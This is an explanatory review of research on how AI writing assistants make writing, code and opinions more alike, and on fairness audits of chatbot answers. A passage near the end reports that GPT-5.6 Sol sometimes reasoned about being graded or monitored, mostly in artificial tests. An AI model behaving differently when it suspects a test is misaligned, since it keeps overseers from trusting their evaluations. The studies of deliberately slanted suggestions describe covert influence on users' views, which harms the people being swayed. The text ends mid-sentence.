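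The evidence for this direction is weaker than the evidence that the texts became more alike. The model supplied 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one, so Indian writing may have moved further partly because it contained more of the model's words. Agarwal and colleagues reply that heavier reliance on the model is itself a cultural difference, and that adjusting for it could hide the harm. Their reply is reasonable as a description of what happens in practice, but it doesn't establish why Indian writing moved further.

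The significance tests also treated 6,960 similarity scores between Indian and American texts as independent, although the scores came from only 118 people and each text appeared in 24 to 36 pairs. The results are therefore less certain than the published figures suggest, and the paper doesn't test whether 0.22 is reliably larger than 0.12.

A classifier trained to predict each writer's country gave further evidence of convergence. Its accuracy on the emails fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60% with them, only slightly better than the 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian". However, it had only 65 emails written with suggestions to learn from, so it could easily have missed remaining differences between the countries.

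### The festival stays, the description changes

The Indian participants often rejected the subjects the model suggested. Its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but only five of the 36 Indians who received suggestions wrote about Christmas, about the same share as among those who received none (three of 24). Its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi. Sushi appeared in three of the Indians' essays written with suggestions and in none of those written without them, but these numbers are too small to show a change in taste.

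The model had more influence on how people described their subject. One Indian participant, writing about Diwali without AI suggestions, mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, writing with suggestions, described sweets, new clothes, gifts, family gatherings and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", much of which would also fit Christmas. The second essay still mentioned diyas (small lamps) and painting the house to welcome prosperity. These are two examples by different people, so we can't tell from them what the second writer would have written alone.

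*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) similarly reports that shared AI tools may standardise how people express their solutions without necessarily narrowing their choice of strategies.

Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because the AI suggestions did not significantly reduce grammatical errors in the Indian texts. The suggestions did increase the variety of words in those texts to about the American level. Texts can therefore become more alike even as each one uses more varied words.

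With suggestions, Indians took an average of 180 seconds per text instead of 278 (35% less), and Americans took 161 instead of 232 (30% less). The difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because they wrote more words per second for each suggestion they accepted. That measure counts a writer's whole speed, not just the speed the suggestions added, and divides it by the number of suggestions accepted, so it favours people who already type fast or who accept few suggestions. Indians changed at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. This is better evidence that the suggestions fit Indians poorly, though Indians had also accepted more suggestions and so had more to change.

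### Better stories that are more alike

*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an influential earlier study by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which raters found short stories written with AI more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another. A writer who sees only their own improved story therefore has good reason to keep using the model. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) also found that ideas people produced with ChatGPT were more alike than ideas people produced without it.

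*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with generative AI and people working alone. It found a small loss of variety that publication bias did not explain. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the pooled effect as d = 0.334. By the same bell-curve calculation as before, a random assisted pair would be more alike than a random unassisted pair about 59% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because some studies measured similarity with software and others used expert ratings.

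According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the effect was strongest when people proposed solutions to a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker when they listed creative uses for a paperclip. The review found no strong evidence that the effect differed between such open-ended exercises and writing or visual art. People may rely more on a model's predictable suggestions when a problem is narrow. But studies of different tasks can also differ in their participants and models, so the comparison doesn't establish that explanation.

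A few of the studies compared real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and also found a small fall in variety. In a few others, people did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas remained more alike. This suggests that a model's influence can outlast its use, but De Rooij and Biskjaer treat the result as preliminary because few studies tested it.

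### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

A default in AI-written text can also affect the opinions of the person editing the text, much as pictures of workers can affect beliefs about the workers' ages. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without AI. The second got suggestions from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good. The third got suggestions from the same model with hidden instructions to argue that it is bad.

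Other people then judged the opinion in each sentence. The suggestions moved the posts towards the model's side (d of about 0.5). In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who wrote with the favourable model said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Survey opinions shifted less than half as much as the writing did (d of 0.22 for the favourable model and 0.19 for the critical one), so participants don't seem to have adopted every view they allowed into their posts.

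Some of the shift in writing came from haste. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society), the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds moved by 0.38, while those of people who took four to six minutes moved by 0.20. But few participants accepted everything the model suggested. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. Most did not notice the slant in its suggestions. Even among those whose own view was the opposite, only 30% recognised that the suggestions were unbalanced.

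Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026). Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) describes their two experiments. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with GPT-3.5 suggestions that favoured it. On a five-point scale, those who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the position the suggestions favoured than people who wrote alone. Another group read a list of the model's arguments before writing and shifted less, so new information can't fully explain the shift. People may partly infer what they believe from what they have just written.

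The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. This group was self-selected, which may have made its shift look smaller than it was. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably leaned against the model's position from the start.

The other experiment used GPT-4 and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so they could measure how far each person's views shifted. Participants who received slanted suggestions shifted towards the view the suggestions favoured, while the control group did not shift. Warning people about the slant beforehand, or telling them immediately afterwards, did not reduce the effect. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete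 may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

Neither study shows whether the change lasts, because the researchers measured final opinions soon after the writing task. The gap of several weeks came before the task. The slant was also deliberate and strong. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended side. An ordinary assistant may lean less on a given issue, or not at all. The experiments show that a consistent slant can shift people's opinions, but the size of the effect in everyday products depends on how far those products lean. If a product leans the same way for everyone, the shifts will add up across users instead of cancelling out.

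### When the model writes most of the essay

Heavy use of an ordinary chatbot may lead people to write essays that take neither side, whereas slanted suggestions push them towards one. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. Random assignment gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Of these, 28 had it write less than 40% of their text, including 12 who refused to use it for writing at all. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

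Compared with the 45 people who had no model, the heavy users were 68.9% more likely, in relative terms, to submit an essay that took neither side. They also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, yet were about as satisfied with them.

Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as an effect of heavy use, but they randomized only access to the model. Participants chose how much to use it, and those with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write for them. A fair test would compare all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, neutral essays would be about 34% more common among the 55 than among the 45. In a study this small, that difference would probably not be statistically significant.

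A second part of the study avoids the problem of self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays on self-driving cars and revised them after expert feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The models changed the essays much more than the students had. Even when asked for minimal edits, they removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns, which made the writing less personal. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%.

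Some edits changed the argument. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, removed the "perhaps", and kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The student might have caught this error, but this part of the study gave writers no chance to reject the models' edits, so it shows how models change a draft but not how many of the changes a writer would keep.

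### From paid tasks to everyday writing

Most of these tasks took a few minutes, and participants had little reason to care about the result. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for about six minutes' work. Novelists and job applicants would probably edit more carefully, because they gain by standing out. People writing a routine email to a boss may make about as much effort as the paid participants did.

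The experiments also used older models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), and much more capable ones have since replaced them. People might accept more text from a model that writes better, or a newer model might adapt more closely to the writer's own style. The models from 2025 and 2026 that Schaeffer and colleagues tested still repeated themselves about as much as earlier ones, so the underlying sameness has probably not disappeared.

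People's role in writing is changing too. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most experiments, a person is in charge and the model makes suggestions. When a model runs most of the process and a person contributes at only one stage, that person may never get to judge a default introduced at another stage.

Each of these writing experiments gave all its assisted participants the same model, while real users are spread across several. The effect would shrink if those models had different defaults. With four equally popular models whose defaults had nothing in common, the rise of 0.06 in similarity between Indian and American texts would fall to about 0.015. Real models' defaults partly overlap, so the rise is probably between 0.015 and 0.06 for the general public, and closer to 0.06 in a school or company that gives everyone the same model.

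## Changes in published writing and code

Published work shows which of a model's defaults remain when people write for their own purposes with tools they chose. Researchers don't randomly assign these authors to use AI, so they compare work from before and after a date when many people gained access to it. They usually use 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Comparing averages before and after that date can mislead, because writing was already changing. *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) fitted a straight line to each measure of style in abstracts from 2014 to 2022 on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, and extended the lines to 2023. The actual 2023 abstracts differed from the predictions on every measure, but one year of data can't show whether style jumped to a new level or began to change faster.

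An interrupted time series estimates both, given enough data after the date:

y = β₀ + β₁ · t + β₂ · Post + β₃ · (t × Post) + error

Here t is the number of months since the release (negative before it), and Post is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The slope before the release is β₁, the jump at the release is β₂, and the change in slope is β₃, so the slope after the release is β₁ + β₃. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued, and it can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of anything else that began at about the same time.

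### The number 42

Kaggle is a website that runs machine-learning contests in which everyone works on the same problem. For *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Gordon Burtch of Boston University analysed 61,565 Python programs that contestants had published for 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026. About 41% of them set a random seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices so that other people can reproduce the result. Programmers generally think it doesn't matter which number they use. Many already used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

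By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a seed used 42 at least once. The share rose by 0.31 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release and by about 1.23 afterwards. The paper's main text gives the later rate as 0.92, but that is the estimate of β₃, the increase in the slope, which must be added to the earlier rate (0.315 + 0.918). The data confirm the higher rate. The fitted line is at 42.5% just after the release, and a rise of 1.23 points a month would take it to about 94% by May 2026, close to the actual share. A rise of 0.92 would have taken it only to about 81%, and the old rate to about 55%.

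The estimated jump at the release was close to zero, as expected if people adopted AI assistants gradually. Burtch found nearly the same pattern in machine-learning code shared on GitHub. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o also favours 42 outside programming, when asked for random numbers.

### Similar wording, different methods

A shared seed matters little by itself, so Burtch also measured how similar the rest of the code was. He took each contestant's last entry before the deadline, removed comments and seed values, and compared it only with other entries to the same contest. One measure, TF-IDF, compares the wording of the code and gives more weight to terms that are rare in other programs. The other compares embeddings from a model trained to place programs that do similar jobs close together.

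He checked the two measures on 25 test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. Programs that differed only in names were 0.75 apart in wording but only 0.03 apart in the embeddings, while programs that differed only in method were 0.10 apart in wording and 0.27 in the embeddings.

An average distance can hide groups, so he also calculated an effective rank for each contest. This applies the Shannon version of the effective number to the directions in which programs differ:

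effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ · ln pₖ), summed over all directions k

Here pₖ is the share of the variation along direction k. Programs that varied equally along ten independent directions would have an effective rank of 10.

| Measure | Level at release | Monthly trend before | Change in monthly trend (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in wording | 0.777 | 0.0000 | −0.0017 (−0.0029 to −0.0005) |
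| Distance in approach | 0.556 | +0.0005 | −0.0007 (−0.0021 to +0.0006) |
| Effective rank, wording | 33.5 | +0.050 | −0.160 (−0.239 to −0.081) |
| Effective rank, approach | 25.2 | −0.004 | +0.044 (−0.019 to +0.106) |

The code became more alike in wording, but Burtch detected no narrowing in approach. The distance measure is weak evidence against narrowing because its interval includes −0.0017, the estimate for wording, so approaches could have converged just as fast without the test detecting it. The effective rank is stronger evidence because even the lower end of its interval is far from the fall in wording. A second embedding model also gave estimates close to zero.

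Variable names, library names and the commands for loading and plotting data converged most. Calls to machine-learning algorithms, which largely determine how a program solves the problem, did not converge significantly. Burtch attributes the difference to contestants making some choices themselves and leaving the rest to the model's defaults. For example, someone might ask an assistant for a particular algorithm without specifying the seed or the variable names.

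This fits what Agarwal and colleagues saw when Indian participants kept their own festivals but described them in the model's terms. Burtch had no record of what contestants asked their assistants, so he inferred what they had delegated from the finished code. Kaggle also rewards contestants for beating their rivals, which gives them a reason to keep control of the method. Burtch expects more convergence in routine programming, where a developer may want a bug fixed and not care how, and among users who think the model knows better than they do.

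Even on Kaggle, similar code may carry a risk. Contestants see their scores on a public test set during a contest, but scores on a private test set decide the winner. Across 129 contests, Burtch found that scores tended to fall further from the public test to the private one when the published programs were more alike. He measured the fall only for teams that had published no code, so that no program counted towards both the similarity and the fall. Scores fell no further in the typical contest with similar code than in the typical contest with varied code, but severe falls were about twice as common in the contests with the most similar code. Similarity varied mostly between contests rather than over time, so this result is weak evidence about AI's contribution.

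### Stories, local news and abstracts

The largest study of prose is *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, by Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2025 and in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. Its three studies cover more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. The first used 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch, and 80,238 arXiv abstracts on language processing and computer vision.

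The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity, including the share of its words that are distinct and the distance between grammatically linked words. They calculated the variance of each measure among texts from the same month, then averaged the five variances. A low average means that the texts are about equally complex, though their words and subjects can still differ.

Variance dropped after ChatGPT's release. In the arXiv abstracts it had already been falling, so a plain before-and-after comparison would have included part of an older trend in ChatGPT's apparent effect. The researchers also used a Granger test, which checks whether adding past AI use improves a prediction of variance made from past variance. It improved the prediction for Reddit and arXiv, but not for Patch, where the data end only a year after the release. A positive result shows that one series helps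 to forecast the other, but a third factor could cause both.

In a separate experiment, the researchers had three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT under various instructions. The table shows the change in variance for two of the instructions, calculated from rounded figures.

| Model | arXiv: rephrase | arXiv: fix grammar | Reddit: rephrase | Reddit: fix grammar |
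|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues give the range of statistically significant reductions as 21–50%. This excludes the case where Llama 3 made abstracts more varied. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants.

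They also do not measure how much variety the internet has lost. If a quarter of Reddit stories passed through a model that cuts variance by 30%, the variance of all the stories would fall by about 7.5%. It would fall by less if the rewritten stories were also more complex on average, because the difference between the two groups would add variance.

The rewriting mostly preserved the content. According to Nature Asia, 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to their originals, and four of the researchers compared 20 pairs by eye and found almost no differences. A rewritten text can still score high despite a small but important change, such as Claude Haiku's reversal of a student's claim about self-driving cars.

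In the second study, Sourati and colleagues tested whether rewriting a text hides its writer's traits, such as age, personality and political party. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from people's original writing, then applied them to the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average. For party, it fell from 0.664 to 0.591 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.490. Republicans' texts were also more likely to look like Democrats' after rewriting.

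The party results come from speeches by members of the US Congress, so they may not hold for ordinary emails. The classifiers were also not trained on rewritten text. A classifier trained on rewritten speeches might detect some clues to a writer's party that these missed.

The third study compared how well certain kinds of words indicated a writer's traits before and after rewriting. Women's texts originally had more negative-emotion words than men's, and rewriting reduced that gap from 0.25 standard deviations to 0.09. Other reported losses are much smaller. For example, the correlation between extraversion and pronoun use fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, although that was enough to make it no longer statistically significant.

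### Whose scientific writing changes

Cong and Zhu (2025), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, analysed more than 627,000 arXiv papers. They trained separate models for different disciplines and types of revision to recognise the style of ChatGPT-revised text. Use of AI differed substantially by discipline, gender, native language and career stage. An average for all of science can therefore combine large changes in some groups' writing with small changes in others'.

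Whether convergence is a loss also depends on the writer's native language. *Bridging Language Barriers* (2025) compared more than a million arXiv abstracts from before and after ChatGPT's release and found that native and non-native English speakers became more alike in the variety of words they used. Researchers whom reviewers once marked down for limited English may welcome that change, even though it makes scientific prose less varied. The study inferred each author's native language from the origin of their name, so it will have misclassified many people, such as British scientists with Chinese surnames.

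Vocabulary has also changed in ways that convergence doesn't describe. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk studied more than 37,000 papers on language processing from 2020 to 2024 and found that some words came to have more specialised uses and others more general ones.

### Other possible causes

An influx of beginners who rely on AI could make the average Kaggle program more standard even if no existing contestant changed their habits. Burtch therefore repeated the analysis with contestants who had entered before ChatGPT's release, comparing each person's later programs with their earlier ones. The distance between their programs and other contestants' still fell by 0.032 in wording, but barely changed in approach. The trend for all contestants implies a fall of about 0.07 by mid-2026, so newcomers may explain part of that fall, although the two analyses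 use different starting points. Sourati and colleagues compared stories from different months rather than following the same authors over time, so a change in who posts stories on Reddit could have contributed to their result.

Changes in wording can also reflect changes in subject. Burtch compared programs only within a contest, and the fall in the effective rank of wording remained after he adjusted for each contest's description, size and prize. In scientific writing, the kinds of words that spread can help show whether a change in subject is responsible. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT drives rise of ‘flowery language’ in journal abstracts* describes a study of biomedical papers in which the Covid-19 pandemic brought a surge in nouns such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". Those words reflect the papers' subject, whereas the language associated with ChatGPT, such as "meticulously delving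 into the intricate web", could appear in a paper about anything.

People also copy one another. Seed 42 was spreading before ChatGPT, and contestants can read each other's published code. Burtch excluded programs that were explicit copies, but someone can pick up a habit without copying a whole file. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that words ChatGPT tends to use, such as "delve" and "meticulous", are becoming more common in everyday conversation. Sourati told USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, that people who don't use language models may feel pressure to write like those around them. He and his colleagues suggest this pressure as a reason why variance fell on Patch without a measurable link to AI use, though a cause unrelated to AI could also explain the result.

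Choosing between these explanations requires knowing who used AI, and the detectors are imperfect. Sourati and colleagues used Binoculars, which flags text whose words a language model can easily predict. In benchmark tests, it correctly identified over 95% of AI text and wrongly flagged under 1% of human text, but nobody has systematically tested it on text that people and models wrote together. Its predictability score also partly overlaps with the outcome, because one of the five complexity measures is how unpredictable a text's words are. The researchers reply that they compare how predictable texts are with how much their complexity varies, which reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

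Researchers can estimate AI use across a collection without judging each text. Liang and colleagues (2025) used word frequencies to estimate the share of AI-modified text in sets of papers. When they tested the method on mixtures containing 0% to 25% AI-modified text, the estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. Times Higher Education reports that a study of unusual words found that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. These estimates don't identify which authors used AI, so they can't link a person's AI use to a change in that person's style.

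Burtch trained a classifier to recognise AI-written comments in code. By mid-2026 it flagged about 17% of programs. Among programs by the same contestant and in the same contest, moving from the bottom to the top of the classifier's scale raised the chance of using seed 42 by 12.5 percentage points. If 17% of programs made that move, the overall share using seed 42 would rise by about 2 points, but the actual share was about 37 points above the old trend. Many contestants probably delete the comments or use an assistant that leaves few traces, and imitation may account for some of the rest of the gap, though how much can't be determined from the data.

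### Does similar style mean similar ideas?

Johnson, Duckworth and Green studied the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants and found that, after ChatGPT's release, the essays used more varied words, but their sentences and overall content became more alike in meaning. This is almost the reverse of the Kaggle result, where wording converged while approaches stayed varied. Three controlled experiments also linked AI use to the pattern in the essays, so a change in who applied is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The first version of the study, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, describes the data as coming from four US universities.

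The difference could come from what people delegate to the model. A Kaggle contestant may choose the method and leave only the wording to the model, while an applicant with no idea what to write about may ask it for a theme. The contestant also gets a score that reveals a bad method, but the applicant gets no similar feedback on a common theme. Neither study has direct evidence of these choices. The comparison is also imperfect because ideas are easier to separate from wording in code than in essays. Burtch could change a program's variable names without changing what it did, whereas a new phrase in an essay about grief often changes the meaning a little.

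*AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) describes another study of over 2,000 admissions essays. Each extra human essay added more new ideas to the pool than each extra AI-generated one, and the gap widened as the pool grew. No applicant reviewed the AI essays to reject familiar ideas, so the study shows what models produce on their own, which may differ from what applicants would submit.

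The range of ideas can also narrow for reasons unrelated to style. A study in Nature of 41.3 million research papers found that AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists, according to the University of Chicago. Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. The papers span four decades, according to the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, so most predate ChatGPT. The result therefore can't mainly reflect chatbots suggesting the same phrases.

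Requarth points out that AI tools need large datasets, which can draw researchers away from questions with little data. He also blames scientific incentives, because scientists who must publish steadily to keep their jobs have reason to choose safe projects, and AI lets them finish more of those in the same time.

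## Audits of real conversations

Most of what chatbots write, such as emails, cover letters, bedtime stories and advice about a rash, stays private and doesn't appear in published essays, programs and papers. The companies that run chatbots have records of these conversations, so they can test a model on real requests instead of prompts a researcher invented.

OpenAI's October 2024 study of first-person fairness set the pattern for audits of real conversations. First-person fairness means fairness to the person using the chatbot, rather than to someone it assesses, such as a job applicant. ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats, and the study tested whether the name changes the answers.

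### The same request under another name

The researchers took the first message of a real chat and had the model answer it under different stored names, some more common among women and some among men. They ran the same comparison with names associated with Black, Asian, Hispanic and White Americans. They didn't need to know the real user's sex or race for this paired-prompt test, because they supplied the names themselves.

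In one of the study's examples, a user asked for five simple projects for "ECE". The model suggested projects in early childhood education when the user had a woman's name, and in electrical and computer engineering when the user had a man's name.

A language model then compared the answers. For each pair, it judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Some pairs will fit a stereotype by luck, because a model asked twice for a story may write about a nurse once and an engineer once. If the name has no effect, the nurse story will go to Ashley about as often as to Brian. The study therefore also counted reverse stereotypes, where the answers fit the stereotype only if the names are swapped, and subtracted them:

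net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that fit its reverse

Suppose 3% of pairs fit a stereotype and 3% fit its reverse. The net rate is zero, and the name probably had no effect. If the shares are 3.4% and 2.6%, the net rate is 0.8%.

The subtraction removes the effect of chance, but it can also remove real bias. A model that leans towards a stereotype in stories and against it in career advice could have a net rate near zero. Models showed a similar pattern in Törnberg's tests, rating people with Black names as more hireable but less self-disciplined. Reporting each task separately makes such cancelling easier to spot.

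To find differences that nobody had thought to look for, the researchers also had the language model read batches of paired answers and propose features that seemed to differ between groups, such as "general and layman-friendly language". It then checked those features across thousands of chats. If names had no effect, each group's answers should show a feature more strongly in about half the pairs. Reliably telling 53% from 50% would take about 2,200 pairs.

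### What the study found

OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* covered two genders, four racial and ethnic groups, six models, and 66 tasks in nine domains. On random English requests, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in under 0.1% of pairs of responses. The rate was over 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, wrote stories.

Both figures can be true because most requests leave little room for a stereotype. If stories made up one request in a hundred and every other task had a rate of zero, a 2% rate for stories would produce an overall rate of only 0.02%. A company that published only the overall rate would hide a problem that someone who often asks for stories could run into repeatedly.

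The biases were 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before. Post-training can therefore reduce unequal treatment of users, though Karouzos and colleagues found that it can also remove much of a model's variety. The two effects may be connected, since a model that gives everyone the same story can't treat Ashley and Brian differently.

The largest limitation of a name test is that it measures unequal treatment of users, so it misses defaults that all users share. If a chatbot makes every chief executive a man whatever the user's name, the paired answers match and the test records no bias. It would also miss a river metaphor that every user receives. Detecting these defaults requires comparing the answers with an outside reference.

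The judge's ratings closely matched people's for gender but less closely for some kinds of racial bias, so the racial results are less certain. OpenAI acknowledges that many users never share a name and that other details they reveal probably also affect the answers. The study mainly covered English text and common US names. It replayed only the first message, so it can't show whether differences grow or shrink over a conversation.

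### Later tests at OpenAI

OpenAI now reports a related test in some of its system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's safety tests. A simulated user writes "Hi, I'm" followed by a name, the model greets them, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." GPT-4o then compares the answers given to users with men's names and users with women's names. The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini's answers to them were often biased.

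OpenAI says these prompts are about ten times as hard as ordinary traffic, so it divides the result by ten to estimate how often answers would be biased in normal use. The table, from the GPT-5.5 card (2026), also shows the scores before division.

| Model | Score on the hard prompts | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.8% | 1.28% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 1.00% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 8.8% | 0.88% |
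| GPT-5.5 | 11.2% | 1.12% |

The 2024 figure of under 0.1% came from random requests and stored names, while this test uses selected prompts and a name given in the chat. The more than tenfold difference therefore doesn't show that bias has risen. The scores also don't show a trend among the four models. If each prompt counts as either biased or not, a score of 11.2% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way from chance alone. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 performs on par with GPT-5.1 and falls within the confidence intervals of the other two models.

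Hard prompts make a small test more informative. At a net rate of 0.1%, 600 prompts would produce less than one net case on average, too few to compare models. But these prompts were classed as hard based on GPT-4o mini's answers. A newer model may have different weaknesses, which the test could miss, and the gap between hard prompts and ordinary traffic may no longer be tenfold. The test also covers only gender.

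The GPT-5.6 card, also from 2026, describes the same test and charts the results. A separate finding in the card supports testing on real requests. OpenAI looked for signs that GPT-5.6 Sol was reasoning about how it would be graded or monitored, and found that this was very rare in simulations of real use and much more common in some artificial tests, especially impossible coding tasks. A model that doesn't detect a test is less likely to behave differently during one, though OpenAI could find only the reasoning that the model wrote out.

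OpenAI has also used real conversations to study political bias. It estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show such bias, Fox News reported. That is a share of all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

### When the judge misses the culture

A judge that performs well on average can still misjudge answers for users in particular countries. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) studied this for six behaviours, including implicit stereotyping, political bias and reinforcing a user's delusions. They adapted Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which language models invent test scenarios, play the user and score the resulting conversations.

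Sixty annotators, five from each of 12 countries, first judged 31 short scenarios each. One scenario involved *usog*, a Filipino folk explanation for illness. The AI rejected it as a medical cause but helped the user keep a log for a doctor. Annotators had to decide whether that help validated the belief, partly validated it, or didn't validate it.

The scenarios tested 11 questions of interpretation, such as whether an accurate statistic can be a stereotype. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one question. Annotators from Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria said the AI was stereotyping where annotators elsewhere said it was doing so only partly or not at all.

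These differences may not come from national standards. Each country's annotators saw scenarios written for their own country, so the Nigerian annotators may have been stricter, or the Nigerian scenarios may have contained clearer stereotypes. Five people are also too few to represent a country. Ayad and colleagues measured agreement within each country with weighted kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.10 in France, so five other French annotators might easily have produced different majority answers.

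The researchers then gave the same scenarios to four language models and chose Google's Gemini 3 Flash as their judge. Its ratings matched the human majority 67.7% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.63. Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same kappa but cost much more. All four models' ratings were closest to human ratings in countries where people agreed with one another, so some of the apparent errors reflect human disagreement. Ayad and colleagues report that the models' ratings tended towards one common view and varied less between countries than the annotators' ratings did. An audit that relied on such a judge would tend to apply the same standard of stereotyping in Lagos and Berlin.

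The main experiment tested 13 models with and without a cultural setting. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4o's average stereotyping score was 2.9 without a setting and 5.5 across the 12 countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5's political bias score fell from 8.8 without a setting to 2.7 with one. The scenarios also changed, so these gaps don't measure the size of a judge's error. Scenarios without a country often raised disputes between American conservatives and progressives, while many of the others concerned religion or colonial history.

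To isolate the judge's error, researchers would have to score the same conversations with and without cultural context and compare both sets of scores with local people's judgements. The gaps do show that a model can pass or fail depending on the setting. For stereotyping, though, only three of the 13 models (GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) showed a clear difference, and all three scored worse when the scenario had a national setting. The experiment used only English, so it can't show how the models behave in Urdu or Tagalog.

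### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to know how its chatbot portrays chief executives in stories for American users, and whether the user's name changes the portrayal. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the US population shares, which come from Zheng and colleagues.

The company first defines the population of requests as opening messages in English, from US users, that ask for fiction about a chief executive without specifying the character's gender. If one chat in 5,000 qualifies, the company has to search 50 million chats to find 10,000. Software filters the chats, and people check a sample of what it accepted and rejected. The company takes at most one request per user so that someone who asked for 300 office stories doesn't count 300 times.

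The company then chooses a reference distribution before looking at any results. To test the effect of names, it uses the stories written under the other group's names. To test the portrayal itself, it needs an outside figure, such as women's share of US residents if its fiction should reflect the public, or their share of US chief executives if it should reflect who holds that job now. To test whether the chatbot has changed what fiction looks like, it would need stories people wrote without AI.

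Detecting a gap of two percentage points takes about 9,800 stories per group, so the company uses all 10,000 requests. It runs each request twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's. The names come from lists of 40 women's names and 40 men's names, matched for the age and social class they suggest. The company keeps the product's normal settings and hidden instructions, since changing them would test a different product.

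A language model then labels each fictional executive's gender. The choice of model matters because models used as judges have known faults. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, lists a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to the order of the answers, leniency, and favouritism towards models from the judge's own family. *EMPATH* uses a judge from a different company than the model that conducts the test conversations. In an audit of private chats, using another company's model could mean sending users' messages to a competitor. Running another developer's open model on the company's own computers would avoid this.

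The judge finds a female executive in 46% of the stories written under women's names and 43% of those written under men's. People then label 1,000 stories without seeing the judge's labels. The judge recognised 95% of the executives whom people identified as women, but it also labelled 5% of the others as women. A standard correction is:

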